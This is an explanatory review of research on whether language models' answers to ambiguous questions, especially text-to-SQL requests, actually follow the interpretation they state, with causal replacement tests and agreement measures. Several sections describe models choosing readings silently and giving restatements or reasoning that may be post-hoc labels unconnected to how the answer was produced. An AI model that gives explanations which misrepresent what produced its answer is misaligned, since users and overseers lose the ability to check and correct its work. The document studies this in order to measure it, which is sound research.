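# Whether a model's answer follows the interpretation it restated

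## Why models restate ambiguous questions, and what can go wrong

When a question has more than one reasonable reading, a language model will sometimes state which reading it has taken and then answer. It is hard to tell from the reply whether the answer follows that reading. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives an example in which an analyst asks a film-rental database for "the average rental price per day". Suppose there are two films, one renting at $6 for two days and the other at $6 for six. Averaging each film's daily price gives ($3 + $1) / 2, or $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average rental duration gives $6 / 4, or $1.50. Both calculations are sound, and the request does not specify which one the analyst wants.

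An ambiguous question has two or more reasonable readings, or interpretations, that lead to different answers. A restatement is the text in a model's output that identifies which interpretation the model is answering, such as "I take this to mean the average of each film's daily price".

The choice of interpretation can matter a good deal. On the full film database, the two interpretations give different figures for every film rating and can reverse a ranking. G-rated films cost more per day than R-rated ones if one averages the daily prices (0.668 against 0.662), but less if one divides the averages (0.597 against 0.616). Xu and colleagues also point to a well-known economics study of public debt, which averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries and reported that the economies of heavily indebted countries shrank by 0.1% a year. With corrected data and every year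 counted equally, they grew by 2.2% a year.

Xu and colleagues gave the film request to four models, and all four averaged the daily prices. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna mentioned that there was a choice, and only Sonnet also supplied the other calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol chose without telling the user, which the paper calls a silent choice.

### What a restatement is for

A model that notices an ambiguity can reasonably ask the user, list the interpretations and answer each, or state the interpretation it is assuming (*Detect Before You Disambiguate*, 2026). Models seldom mention the ambiguity unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that GPT-4o labelled 80.3% of ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them, but requested clarification on only 0.5% when asked to answer them; for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 68.7% and 4.9%. These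 are older models, and some of the apparent recognition is over-labelling, since GPT-4o also called about 62% of the clear questions ambiguous. The study counted clarifying questions and refusals, so it would have treated a reply that stated an assumption and then answered as a plain answer.

Some developers therefore build the restatement into the product. Cortex Analyst, a tool from the data company Snowflake, turns questions in ordinary English into SQL, the language most databases use for queries. The sample reply in Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API* begins with "We interpreted your question as ..." and then gives the query. If a question is too ambiguous to turn into a query, the tool returns a list of suggested questions instead. According to Vadrevu's *Upgrade from Cortex Analyst to Cortex Agents*, Snowflake now steers customers towards a successor, Cortex Agents, which asks clarifying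 questions during a conversation.

Stating an interpretation is most useful when the user cannot check the answer. Many people who query databases this way do not read SQL. A failed query does them little harm because they can see that it failed, but when a query returns a plausible $1.50, they cannot tell whether it is right. They can, however, read a restatement in English, which lets them check the interpretation instead of the calculation and correct it if it is not what they wanted.

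All of this assumes that the answer uses the restated interpretation. If it doesn't, a user who approves the restatement learns nothing about the number in the answer, and one who corrects it may get a new restatement with the same number.

### Disambiguate, then answer

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the idea. The researchers gave PaLM, then Google's large language model, a prompt containing six worked examples. Three had ambiguous questions and stated an interpretation before the answer, while the other three went straight to the answer. For "Where does the new fallout game take place?" the model should first write "Where does the fallout 76 game take place?" and then "Appalachia".

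They had tried to get PaLM to sort ambiguous questions from clear ones, but their best method was right 58% of the time on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous, barely better than always guessing "ambiguous". Their explanation was that most questions are somewhat ambiguous without their original context. For example, "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually asks for a country, but a fan who lives in the host country may want the cities. They argued that if there is no sharp line between the two kinds of question, the model should establish what a question means before answering it.

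Cole and colleagues express the procedure as a formula, in which q is the question, d an interpretation and a an answer:

P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) · P(d | q)

The formula calculates the probability of an answer a by multiplying the probability of choosing each interpretation d by P(a | d), the probability of giving that answer to it, and adding up the results. Because P(a | d) leaves out the original question q, the formula assumes that the question's wording has no further influence on the answer once the interpretation is fixed. But a language model that writes an interpretation and then an answer in one reply conditions on both the question and the interpretation, so the relevant probability is P(a | q, d). These experiments did not test whether q still matters once d is written, since they did not change the interpretation and check whether the answer changed too.

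Cole and colleagues measured confidence. A system that can decline to answer needs a score that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They sampled ten replies to each question and used the share that matched the model's most favoured answer as the score. On AmbigQA, a set of real search questions for which annotators wrote out the possible interpretations, this score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the probability the model assigned to its answer. If the system had to be right 80% of the time, it could answer 26.2% of the questions using repetition and 17.4% using the model's probability. Using repetition also reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.316 to 0.120, where zero is perfect.

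One of their scoring rules comes closer to testing whether an answer follows the interpretation the model stated. Loose scoring counted an answer as correct if it fitted any interpretation the annotators had listed. Strict scoring required it to fit the listed interpretation whose wording overlapped most with the one the model had written. Under strict scoring, accuracy on AmbigQA fell from 44.8% to 41.9%. On SituatedQA, whose questions leave out a time or a place, it fell by between six and seven points, from about 36% to 29%. So some answers were right for an interpretation other than the one stated. It is hard to say how many, because word overlap is a crude way to match interpretations and probably paired some wrongly.

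### Four relations between restatement and answer

Suppose that, in response to the film request, a model writes a sentence about averaging each film's daily price, then gives an answer. At least four things could have happened.

- The answer uses the restatement. The model builds its query from the sentence it has just written. Had the sentence described a ratio of averages, the answer would have been $1.50.
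- The restatement and the answer both come from the same earlier reading of the question. In processing the request the model has already settled on daily prices. The sentence reports that reading and the query carries it out, but the query does not draw on the sentence. This is a bypass: the model computes the answer from the original question without using the restatement.
- The answer came first, and the model fitted the restatement to it. The sentence is then a post-hoc label. It may describe the calculation perfectly well, much as a caption can describe a photograph.
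- The answer contradicts the restatement. The sentence promises an average of daily prices and the number is $1.50.

A model's restatement and its answer may both come from an interpretation the model chose earlier. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* argues that a model has to understand a question to rephrase it, and that understanding an ambiguous question means resolving its ambiguity. The rephrased question then tends to carry one interpretation, with no sign that another was available. If that is right, the model chooses an interpretation before it writes the restatement, and the answer could draw on that choice directly. This argument is about how rephrasing works, and it doesn't measure where answers come from.

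Use, bypass and post-hoc labelling can all produce identical replies in which there is agreement, meaning that the answer is the one the stated interpretation implies. Xu and colleagues found agreement in nearly all the replies they scored. This is good news for users, but it doesn't show which of the three produced those replies. Only contradiction shows in the text, and a reader can recognize it only by knowing what answer each interpretation would have given. Someone who sees a sentence about daily prices above the figure $1.50, but has neither the SQL nor the underlying data, can't tell whether the two contradict each other.

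For a single answer, agreement with the restatement is nearly all a user needs, because an answer that matches the stated interpretation has not misled them. But the model may produce the restatement and the answer separately from the same reading of the question, without using the restatement to work out the answer. In that case, a longer calculation or wording that favours the other interpretation might make the two disagree, and agreement on easy requests would give little warning of this. Correcting the restatement is also a less dependable way for the user to change the answer, because the answer may not draw on it.

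A model can misread what the asker meant, or it can state one reading and answer another. Suppose an analyst wants the average of the daily prices, which is $2.00, but the question could also mean a ratio of averages, which is $1.50. If the model states the ratio and returns $1.50, it has chosen the wrong reading, but the answer matches the restatement, so the analyst can catch the mistake by reading it. If the model states the average of daily prices and returns $1.50, the restatement is right but the answer is wrong. This error is worse because the correct restatement gives the analyst reason to trust the wrong number. If the model states the ratio and returns $2.00, the analyst rejects the right number because the restatement is wrong. Better guessing about what people mean improves the choice of reading, but does not by itself make the answer follow the stated reading.

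### What the order of writing can settle

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A restatement written after the answer therefore cannot have caused it. A restatement written before the answer may have caused it, but the answer may instead have come from the original question, which is also in the text. A token can depend on any tokens to its left, but that does not show which ones it does depend on (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Correlation or Causation*).

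Text also doesn't always appear on the screen in the order it was written. In a sample exchange in Snowflake's documentation, the tool sends the first half of its explanation ("This is how we interpreted your question"), reports that it is generating and validating the SQL, and then sends the second half, followed by the query. The finished reply shows the whole explanation above the query, so a reader would naturally assume that all of it was written before the SQL was generated. Many current models also reason at length before the visible reply begins, so a restatement at the top of the reply may come late in the process.

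Most research on whether written text drives a model's answer concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the answer. A restatement is like a very short chain of thought, so it too may not reflect what produced the answer. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate two faults that correspond roughly to the distinctions above. Reasoning is inconsistent if it does not match the answer, and unfaithful if it does not match the true reason for the answer. They note that when reasoning and answer have no causal connection, readers can seldom tell from the response alone unless the two visibly conflict.

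Their experiments show how much the cases can differ within a single model. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, long additions and school-level word problems, and replaced the numbers in its written working with random ones before letting it finish. Accuracy on the word problems fell from 74.2% to 1.8%, so those answers evidently came from the working. Accuracy on the additions went from 78.2% to 76.4%, a difference too small to count as an effect, so the model was reaching its sums without the steps it had written out. When the researchers instead left the working alone and suggested a wrong answer in the instructions, accuracy fell to 22.8% on the additions but did not change on the word problems.

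Bao and colleagues altered arithmetic working, not a stated interpretation, so applying their result to restatements is an inference. Still, it would be surprising if the result did not extend to restatements. Fu and colleagues think a language model most likely does a mixture of reasoning from its written steps and explaining an answer it was already likely to give. If so, the four relations can overlap, and an answer can depend partly on the restatement and partly on the original question.

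## What it means for an answer to depend on the restatement

An answer depends on a restatement if a different restatement would have changed the answer in the way the new wording implies. In a diagram of this relationship, one arrow runs from the question X to the restatement M, and another from M to the answer Y. A third runs directly from X to Y because the answer can also draw on the question itself. The choice of interpretation affects the answer through M if the model uses the restatement, and through the direct arrow if the model bypasses it.

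Researchers have drawn similar diagrams for the chain of thought for a few years. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) divides the effect of a problem on its answer into a part that passes through the written reasoning and a part that does not. Fu and colleagues sort models by which arrows an experiment can detect. In a "causal chain", the answer responds to the reasoning but not directly to the instruction. In a "common cause", the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning does not affect the answer. In "full connection", the instruction and the reasoning both affect the answer directly, and in "isolation" neither does.

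Fu and colleagues classified GPT-4 as isolation on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.2% when they put random content into its written working, and did not change when they suggested a wrong answer in the instruction. The answers must have come from the question itself, so this is a bypass in the terms used here. Fu and colleagues test the direct arrow only by adding a misleading suggestion. A model that ignores such suggestions therefore counts as having no direct arrow, even if it solves the whole problem from the question.

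For models that think at length before the visible reply, the thinking is another variable. If the model settles on an interpretation while thinking, replacing the restatement in the reply leaves the thinking in place, and the answer may follow that instead. The answer does not always follow the thinking, though. When Fu and colleagues put random content into the thinking of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, its accuracy on additions fell only from 99.6% to 99.4%, while random content in the visible working cut it to 27.8%.

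### Setting the restatement by hand

An experimenter can't tell from ordinary replies which arrow carried the interpretation, so they choose M instead of leaving it to the model. The notation do(M = m\*) means setting M to m\* regardless of what the model would have written. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) defines this formally. It treats each variable as the output of its own mechanism. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

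A replacement test checks whether a language model's answer depends on its restatement. The experimenter keeps the question, replaces the restatement with a different one, and lets the same model continue from there. In the film-rental example, the experimenter would replace the sentence about averaging daily prices with one about dividing the two averages, and see whether the answer changes from $2.00 to $1.50.

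The experimenter has to know beforehand what the answer should become. If C(m) is the answer that interpretation m implies, then the target answer is C(m\*). Without a target, a change in the answer is hard to interpret. Replacing the restatement with random or garbled text might well change the answer, but that would only show that the model is sensitive to garbled text.

### Counting agreement before and after replacement

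Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) built measures of this kind in *Breaking the Chain* for tasks where C is a fixed rule. In one task, a model grades a chemistry student by marking each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. A model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, left the student's answer unchanged and let the model continue, it gave a grade of 6. In another task, the model traces a short program line by line. One program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 4 and then 8. If the researchers change the 4 in the trace to a 7, the target answer becomes 14.

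Checklists and program traces are not restated interpretations, so applying these measures to restatements extends them. Restatements are also harder to handle, because working out C(m) for one can take a whole database query, whereas a checklist only requires counting true items.

Agreement is the share of answers that match the model's own intermediate text:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m_i) = y_i]

Here N is the number of questions, m_i is what the model wrote for question i, and y_i is its answer. The bracket counts 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. "ID" stands for "in-distribution", meaning that the text is the model's own. The stricter measure also requires the answer after replacement, y\*_i, to match the replaced text, m\*_i:

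F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m_i) = y_i and C(m\*_i) = y\*_i]

F_Strong cannot exceed F_ID. The gap, F_ID − F_Strong, is the share of questions on which the answer agreed with the model's own text but then failed to follow the replacement. Somov and colleagues found an average gap of around 20 percentage points on three of their four task sets.

The gap is hard to interpret without F_ID. A model that agreed with its own text on 4% of questions and also followed the replacement on 2% would have a gap of only 0.02, but it would not be faithful. The researchers therefore also report F_OOD ("out-of-distribution"), the share of answers that match the replaced text regardless of what happened before.

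### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment, a model answers 100 ambiguous questions, each with two readings, A and B. The model restates reading A every time, and 95 of its answers match A. The experimenter then replaces each restatement with B. Sixty of those 95 answers change to match B. Of the 100 answers, thirty still match A and ten match neither reading.

The experimenter also runs a competence control, asking the model for reading B in a question that permits no other reading. The model can compute B for 90 of the questions but fails on the ten whose answers had matched neither value.

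| Questions | Answer under restatement A | Answer after replacement by B | Can compute B when asked outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A's value | B's value | yes |
| 30 | A's value | A's value | yes |
| 5 | A's value | neither | no |
| 5 | not A's value | neither | no |

F_ID is 95/100, or 0.95. F_Strong is 60/100, or 0.60, because only the 60 questions in the top row pass both checks. The gap is 0.35.

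The model did not give B's answer on 35 questions. On five of those, it could not have produced B's answer however closely it followed the text, so they don't count as bypass. Excluding those five leaves 90 questions, and the model followed the replacement on 60 of them, a rate of 0.67. The other 30 are candidates for bypass because the model could compute B, had B in front of it and still gave A's answer.

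The control has to cover every question, including those where the answer did not change. A model that can't work out B may write something that matches neither reading, or it may fall back on the answer it does have, which looks exactly like a bypass. Somov and colleagues handled the same problem by having the model pass its checklist or trace to a program that computes C exactly. The model then doesn't have to calculate C itself, so any mismatch must come from what it passed to the program.

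### What a valid test item needs

A question is suitable for a replacement test if it allows both readings, the readings lead to different answers, and the model under test can compute both answers.

If the question doesn't permit reading B, a model that ignores a restatement of B may be interpreting the question correctly. Xu and colleagues found such questions while looking for ambiguous ones. One was "What is the total number of molecules with double bonded oxygen?" Both models that reviewed it accepted only the reading in which the oxygen is part of the double bond, and not the one that counts any molecule containing both an oxygen atom and a double bond.

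Their procedure for building test items is a practical example of how to meet these conditions. For each database calculation, they write an open request that leaves one choice unsettled and two specific requests that settle it in opposite ways, with everything else the same. They keep a set only if both reviewers agree that each specific request fits only its own reading, and at least one agrees that the open request fits both. Code then runs the two queries and checks that the results differ. Of the 307 sets that passed, two of the researchers kept 232 after reading them, and the reported results use 204.

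Different answers can still be too close to tell apart in practice. In one set, about short-interest figures for stock transactions, the two readings give ratios of 2.04796 and 2.05000 for the same transaction. A model that rounds to two decimal places would write 2.05 either way, so the test couldn't show which reading it followed.

The specific requests also serve as a control for whether a model can compute each reading. In 72% to 94% of the sets where a model left out one of the two readings in reply to the open request, it computed that reading correctly when asked for it alone. Most of the omissions were therefore not failures of calculation. The control is still worth running on current models because they got the omitted reading wrong in the remaining sets.

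Ambiguity depends partly on the model, because not every model can compute both readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) separates world ambiguity, the set of answers a question admits, from model ambiguity, the subset that a particular model knows and can give. The answer to its example question, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the 2016 film can give only one answer, although the question's world ambiguity is unchanged.

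Suppose a model writes "I take this to mean the 2016 film" and answers "Scarlett Johansson". The experimenter changes 2016 to 1967, and the model still answers "Scarlett Johansson". It may have ignored the restatement, or it may have read it properly but had no other answer to give. The test can't distinguish these, so the question is not a valid item for this model.

Tang and colleagues test which answers a model can give by posing an unambiguous version of the question for each one and checking whether the model reliably returns that answer. This is a competence control, though they don't call it one. Larger models could give more of the possible answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set. Tang and colleagues also treat two rewordings as the same if they lead to the same answer, which is sensible for a replacement test because the answer is the only evidence of which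 reading the model used.

Screening items this way complicates comparisons between models. A weaker model will have fewer valid items, and probably easier ones, so its following rate may look better than it should. Comparing two models only on the items that are valid for both would be fairer, but the sample would be smaller.

### When the same question gets different answers

Somov and colleagues switched off random sampling, so each model gave one fixed answer to each prompt. Many systems do sample. The same question and restatement can then produce A's answer on one run and B's on the next, and the thing to measure is how far the restatement shifts the odds:

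P(Y = C(m_B) | X, m_B) − P(Y = C(m_B) | X, m_A)

For two interpretations of a question, A and B, the answer's dependence on the restatement is the probability that the model gives B's answer when the restatement is B, minus the probability that it gives B's answer when the restatement is A. Epidemiologists compare treated and untreated groups in the same way.

The measure is how often a model gives B's answer after restating B, minus how often it gives B's answer after restating A. The subtraction removes answers that would have been B's anyway. Suppose a model gives B's answer on 70 of 100 runs after restating B and on 65 of 100 runs after restating A. The measure is then only 0.05, because the model mostly gives B's answer whichever interpretation it restates. If the second figure were 5, the measure would be 0.65. It is 1 when the answer always follows the restatement, 0 when the restatement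 makes no difference, and negative when restating B makes B's answer less likely.

A difference in probabilities is an average over runs, so it does not determine exactly how often an individual answer depends on the restatement. Tian and Pearl (2013) prove bounds on this frequency in *Probabilities of Causation*. The probability that an answer would be B's under restatement B but not under restatement A is at least as large as the difference above. It is no larger than either the probability of B's answer under restatement B or the probability of some other answer under restatement A. If B's answer appears on 70% of runs after B and 25% after A, the restatement decides the answer on between 45% and 70% of runs.

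The lower figure is exact if, whenever the model would answer B after restating A, it would also answer B after restating B. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity. The assumption seems reasonable for a well-written restatement, but less so for an awkward insertion that might confuse the model.

In medicine, nobody can observe the joint event directly, because the same patient can't both take a drug and not take it. But an experimenter can run a language model twice from the same point with different restatements if sampling is switched off. F_Strong uses these paired runs and counts the questions where the answer matched interpretation A when the restatement was A, and interpretation B when it was B.

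### Necessary and sufficient restatements

"The answer depends on the restatement" can mean that the model would not have given the answer without the restatement, or that the restatement is enough to produce the answer. Tian and Pearl define a probability for each. The probability of necessity is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred.

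*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang et al., 2025) adapts sufficiency and necessity to written reasoning. A chain of reasoning is sufficient to the extent that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into the right one. A step is necessary to the extent that the model would lose the right answer if that step were corrupted and the model rewrote everything after it. Both definitions refer to the correct answer, but an ambiguous question has more than one correct answer. For restatements, the definitions therefore have to refer to the answer that the stated interpretation implies.

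In the invented example, the model can compute B on 90 questions. It gave A's answer to all 90 under restatement A, but 60 of those answers changed to something else when the restatement became B, so the original restatement was necessary in two thirds of the cases. Sufficiency is measured on those 60 questions, where the model did not give A's answer under B. Restatement A produced A's answer on every one, so it was sufficient in all 60 cases.

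Deleting the restatement instead of replacing it would probably give a different result. With only the question, the model might well read it as A again and give the same answer. An answer can therefore change when a rival interpretation replaces the restatement, even if it stays the same when the restatement is deleted. Replacement matters more to a user who corrects the stated interpretation, because the correction is a rival interpretation.

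A restatement can also be necessary without being sufficient. The model may reach B's answer only when it has written B, but still make a calculation error half the time after writing B.

Yu and colleagues applied their definitions by removing steps that scored low on necessity. In one set-up on GSM8K, the average solution shrank from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. A second model judged which steps were necessary, so the exact number of steps is only a rough guide, but much of the reasoning these models wrote was evidently not needed for the answer. The finding concerns steps in arithmetic and may not hold for a sentence that chooses between two readings, because often nothing else in the text settles the choice.

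### Why the front-door criterion is not needed

Somov and colleagues present their test as an application of Pearl's front-door criterion, which was made for a different problem. Suppose someone wants to know whether smoking causes lung cancer but can't run an experiment, and an unobserved gene may both make people crave nicotine and give them cancer. Pearl shows that records of smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer are enough to calculate smoking's effect if three conditions hold. All of that effect must pass through the tar. Smoking and tar must have no hidden common cause. Any connection between tar and cancer, other than tar's own effect on cancer, must run through smoking.

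If the question corresponds to smoking, the restatement to tar and the answer to cancer, then the condition about tar requires the question to affect the answer only through the restatement. This assumes there is no bypass, but the test is supposed to find out whether there is one. It also conflicts with Somov and colleagues' description, in which the model predicts the answer (Y) from both the question (X) and the restatement (M).

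The measures survive this, because an experimenter who sets M directly has no need of the criterion. In Pearl's terms, the answer is the output of some mechanism f:

Y = f(X, M, e)

where e stands for the randomness of sampling. The experimenter holds X fixed, sets M to m\*, runs the model and looks at Y. The front-door formula exists to work out from records what an experiment would have shown, and here the experimenter has run the experiment. The mechanism f can use X as much as it likes. If it ignores M completely, the answer won't move and the following rate will be zero. F_ID and F_Strong are counts of such runs and make no use of the front-door formula.

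Replacing the restatement also helps detect a hidden common cause, such as an earlier internal choice of reading A that produced both the restatement and the answer. Changing the restatement to reading B breaks its link to that choice, but the choice still determines the answer. The answer therefore still follows A, which shows that it did not depend on the restatement even though the two originally agreed.

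The criterion would be too strict even as an ideal. A model that follows its restatement perfectly will usually still need the question for details such as which films or dates the user asked about. Only the choice between readings has to pass through M.

Other work on language models makes the same assumption for a different purpose. *Causal Prompting* (2024) treats the chain of thought as the intermediate variable and states that it simplifies the causal graph to fit the criterion. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes that the chain of thought intercepts every path from the question to the answer. Both papers use the resulting formula to choose better answers. An assumption that is false in detail may still help with that, but it can't support a claim that the answers come from the text.

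*Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) describes relaxed versions of the front-door criterion that permit a direct path. The formula then gives only the indirect effect, the part that passes through the intermediate variable, and requires other assumptions instead.

### Influence without a full explanation

Even a restatement that passes every replacement test may leave out much of what produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) distinguishes unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread over many parts working at once, so a few sentences can only be a compressed account of it.

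Their experiments added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. They looked at cases where the written reasoning did not mention the hint. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but pasted in the reasoning the model had written with it. With the professor hint, that reasoning alone made the suggested option more likely in all three of the smaller models they tested, on all three sets of questions, so it carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The direct effect was often about as large.

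Some of that reasoning may have mentioned the hint, since the model that checked for mentions caught only 31% of those the researchers found by hand. But the distinction doesn't depend on this experiment. A restatement such as "the average of each film's daily price" can fully determine which calculation the model performs without giving a reason for preferring that reading. It also leaves out other choices, such as how to handle a film whose rental period is missing from the database. A replacement test that swaps one kind of average for another would not detect those choices, even if they changed the answer.

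## How often answers agree with the interpretation stated

Agreement is easier to measure than dependence because it requires no intervention. Someone reads the model's stated interpretation and its answer, then decides whether the two match. In recent studies where models wrote both in a single reply, the two matched between 90% and almost 100% of the time.

### Database requests that leave one choice open

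The highest figures come from Xu and colleagues, who used 204 sets of requests. Each set contains an open request and two specific requests that settle what it leaves open. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna answered all three under the same prompt, with instructions to write SQL and briefly note any important assumption they had to make because the request left something open. If the request supported another interpretation, the models were supposed to write SQL for that too.

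Code ran every query and compared the result with the reference results for the two readings. Running a query can't show whether the explanation describes it correctly, so a judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the explanations. It was not told which model had written them. It assessed whether each reply named the choice, meaning that it told the user the request was ambiguous, and whether the stated interpretation matched the SQL.

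When a model stated its interpretation, the statement matched the SQL in 99–100% of responses, so a user who reads such a statement can be fairly confident about what the number in the answer means. The match rate depends on the judge's reading. Xu and colleagues report that the judge did not favour Claude models, but they checked this for its judgments of whether replies named the choice, not whether statements matched queries.

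The figure also leaves out every reply that stated no interpretation. Models mentioned the choice of interpretation in 38–70% of the sets. Among the sets where a model had answered both specific requests correctly, Sonnet returned both readings for the open request in 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Haiku in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. The models got 80–98% of the specific requests right and could usually compute the reading they had left out, so inability explains little of this. The most common outcome for Haiku and Luna was to give a single reading without mentioning the choice, despite being able to compute both.

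In the sets where a model named the choice between two readings and could compute both, it still returned only one of them in 10–65% of cases, depending on the model. Luna did this most often.

Some kinds of choice, such as how to handle ties, almost never surfaced. For example, a query for the top ten films by number of copies in stock can return exactly ten films, or it can return every film that ties with the tenth, which makes 72 in this database. Sonnet returned both readings in only one of the 22 sets about ties that it could compute, compared with 68% of the sets about how to average. A single SQL instruction that caps the number of rows determines how ties are handled, and nothing in the request points to that choice. The models may therefore have stated interpretations mainly where the request's wording drew attention to a choice. Agreement is probably easier in those cases than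 it would be if the models had to describe every choice in their queries.

### Whether the statement came before the query

These statements could have shaped only the queries that the models wrote after them. Xu and colleagues do not specify the order in the paper or its appendices, but their description of the prompt lists the SQL, then the statement, then SQL for other interpretations. If the models kept to that order, the statement could have influenced the alternative query but not the main one. A 99% match would then measure how well models describe SQL they have just written.

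Xu and colleagues also ran the specific requests with a prompt that asked only for SQL. The number of correct answers changed by at most nine out of 204 for any model, and no change was clearly different from zero. So the models did not need to write an explanation to carry out an interpretation that someone had already spelled out, which fits the idea that the explanation is a by-product.

A comparison on specific requests is weak evidence about open requests. A specific request already contains the interpretation, so the model doesn't have to choose one when it writes the statement. On an open request, writing "I average each film's daily price" could commit the model to that calculation, and a comparison on specific requests would miss this effect. The number of correct answers could also stay the same if as many answers became wrong as became right. A more useful comparison would record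 how often each model chose each interpretation of the open requests, with and without writing a statement first. Even this would measure only the effect of writing a statement, not whether the answer follows what the statement says.

The study makes one comparison on open requests, using 55 sets drawn at random. No model's five SQL-only samples contained both readings in more than 14 sets, while a single explained response from Sonnet contained both in 34. The longer prompt used for the explained response explicitly asked for alternative SQL, so the gain may be unrelated to stating an interpretation.

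The same samples give a rough estimate of how often the statement and query would match by chance. If a model nearly always takes the same reading, its statements and queries will usually match even if it chooses the reading separately for each. If the rarer reading has the same chance of appearing in every sample, a chance of about 6% would produce both readings in 14 of 55 sets. Two independent choices would then match about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²). The observed rate of 99–100% is higher, so the statement and the query in a reply are probably connected, but use, bypass and post-hoc labelling would all connect them.

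### Human judgments of interpretations and answers

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, asked people, rather than a judge model, whether each answer matched its stated interpretation. They had trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to list the interpretations of a question with an answer after each. They rewarded only the answers, so the model was not directly trained to make the interpretations match them.

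The ambiguous questions came from two datasets, Abg-CoQA and Ambrosia. In Abg-CoQA, the model reads a passage and answers questions about it in a conversation. After a passage on the history of Silesia, "What other state ruled it?" could mean the state before Bohemia, the state after it, or the ruler in the 14th century. In Ambrosia, the model writes SQL for requests such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers.

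The researchers took 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset, which gave 80 interpretation–answer pairs from Abg-CoQA and 92 from Ambrosia. Three annotators judged whether the interpretation in each pair supported or explained the answer. Averaged over all annotations, they judged 90.0% of the Abg-CoQA pairs and 91.7% of the Ambrosia pairs compatible. All three agreed on 81% of the Abg-CoQA pairs and 84% of the Ambrosia pairs.

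Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between annotators, was only 0.30 and 0.27, which would usually suggest unreliable judgments. Kappa compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same verdict, and P_e is the share expected if they had answered at random in the same proportions. In Abg-CoQA, 90% of verdicts were "compatible", so P_e was 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. P_o was about 87%. Kappa is therefore about 0.05 / 0.18, or a little under 0.3, even though the annotators rarely disagreed. Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted when one verdict is much more common, was 0.84 and 0.87.

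The low kappa partly reflects real disagreement about which pairs were bad. The reported totals imply that the three annotators unanimously rejected at most three of the 80 pairs and at most two of the 92. Most rejections came from pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Clear mismatches were rare, and perhaps one pair in six was debatable.

"Compatible" is also a looser standard than agreement as defined here, which requires the answer to be the one the interpretation implies. Saparina and Lapata told annotators to judge the fit even when the answer was wrong, because they reasoned that users can reject a wrong answer more easily if it comes with an explanation. An annotator could accept "The Holy Roman Empire" as an answer to "which state came after Bohemia?", although the dataset's answer is the early Polish state. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026),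 a clinical database study, uses a stricter rule, under which an answer is correct only if it matches the reference answer for the interpretation the model was given. The rule penalises a model that gives the same answer to different interpretations, or a valid answer to the wrong one. However, the interpretations come from the dataset, so the rule does not score interpretations that models state themselves.

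### How the mismatches look

Saparina and Lapata reviewed the same 60 questions to see what had gone wrong. On the conversational questions, the model sometimes wrote a valid interpretation but then gave a factually wrong answer, for instance about a different person from the one the interpretation implied. On the database questions, it sometimes wrote a correct interpretation but then a query that did not implement it, such as one that added unrequested ID columns. Some queries would not run, and the model had noted the fault in an SQL comment.

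These errors are reported without counts and have more than one possible cause. A query with an extra ID column may still follow the stated reading on the ambiguous point. Naming the wrong person is more worrying, but it could come from misreading the passage as easily as from ignoring the interpretation. A replacement test with a competence control would help separate these explanations.

Some restatements paraphrased the question without resolving its ambiguity, and others consisted only of "The question is ambiguous". A restatement that permits both readings is compatible with either answer, so it can pass an agreement check without showing the user which reading the answer is based on. Any agreement score should be reported with the number of restatements that specify one reading.

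The model could also list several interpretations that made no difference to the query's logic. For one version of the film request, it listed five, four of which led to queries with the same logic in slightly different SQL. The only difference that mattered was whether the budget applied to both genres. A user might expect five different answers, but could find the duplicates by comparing the query results.

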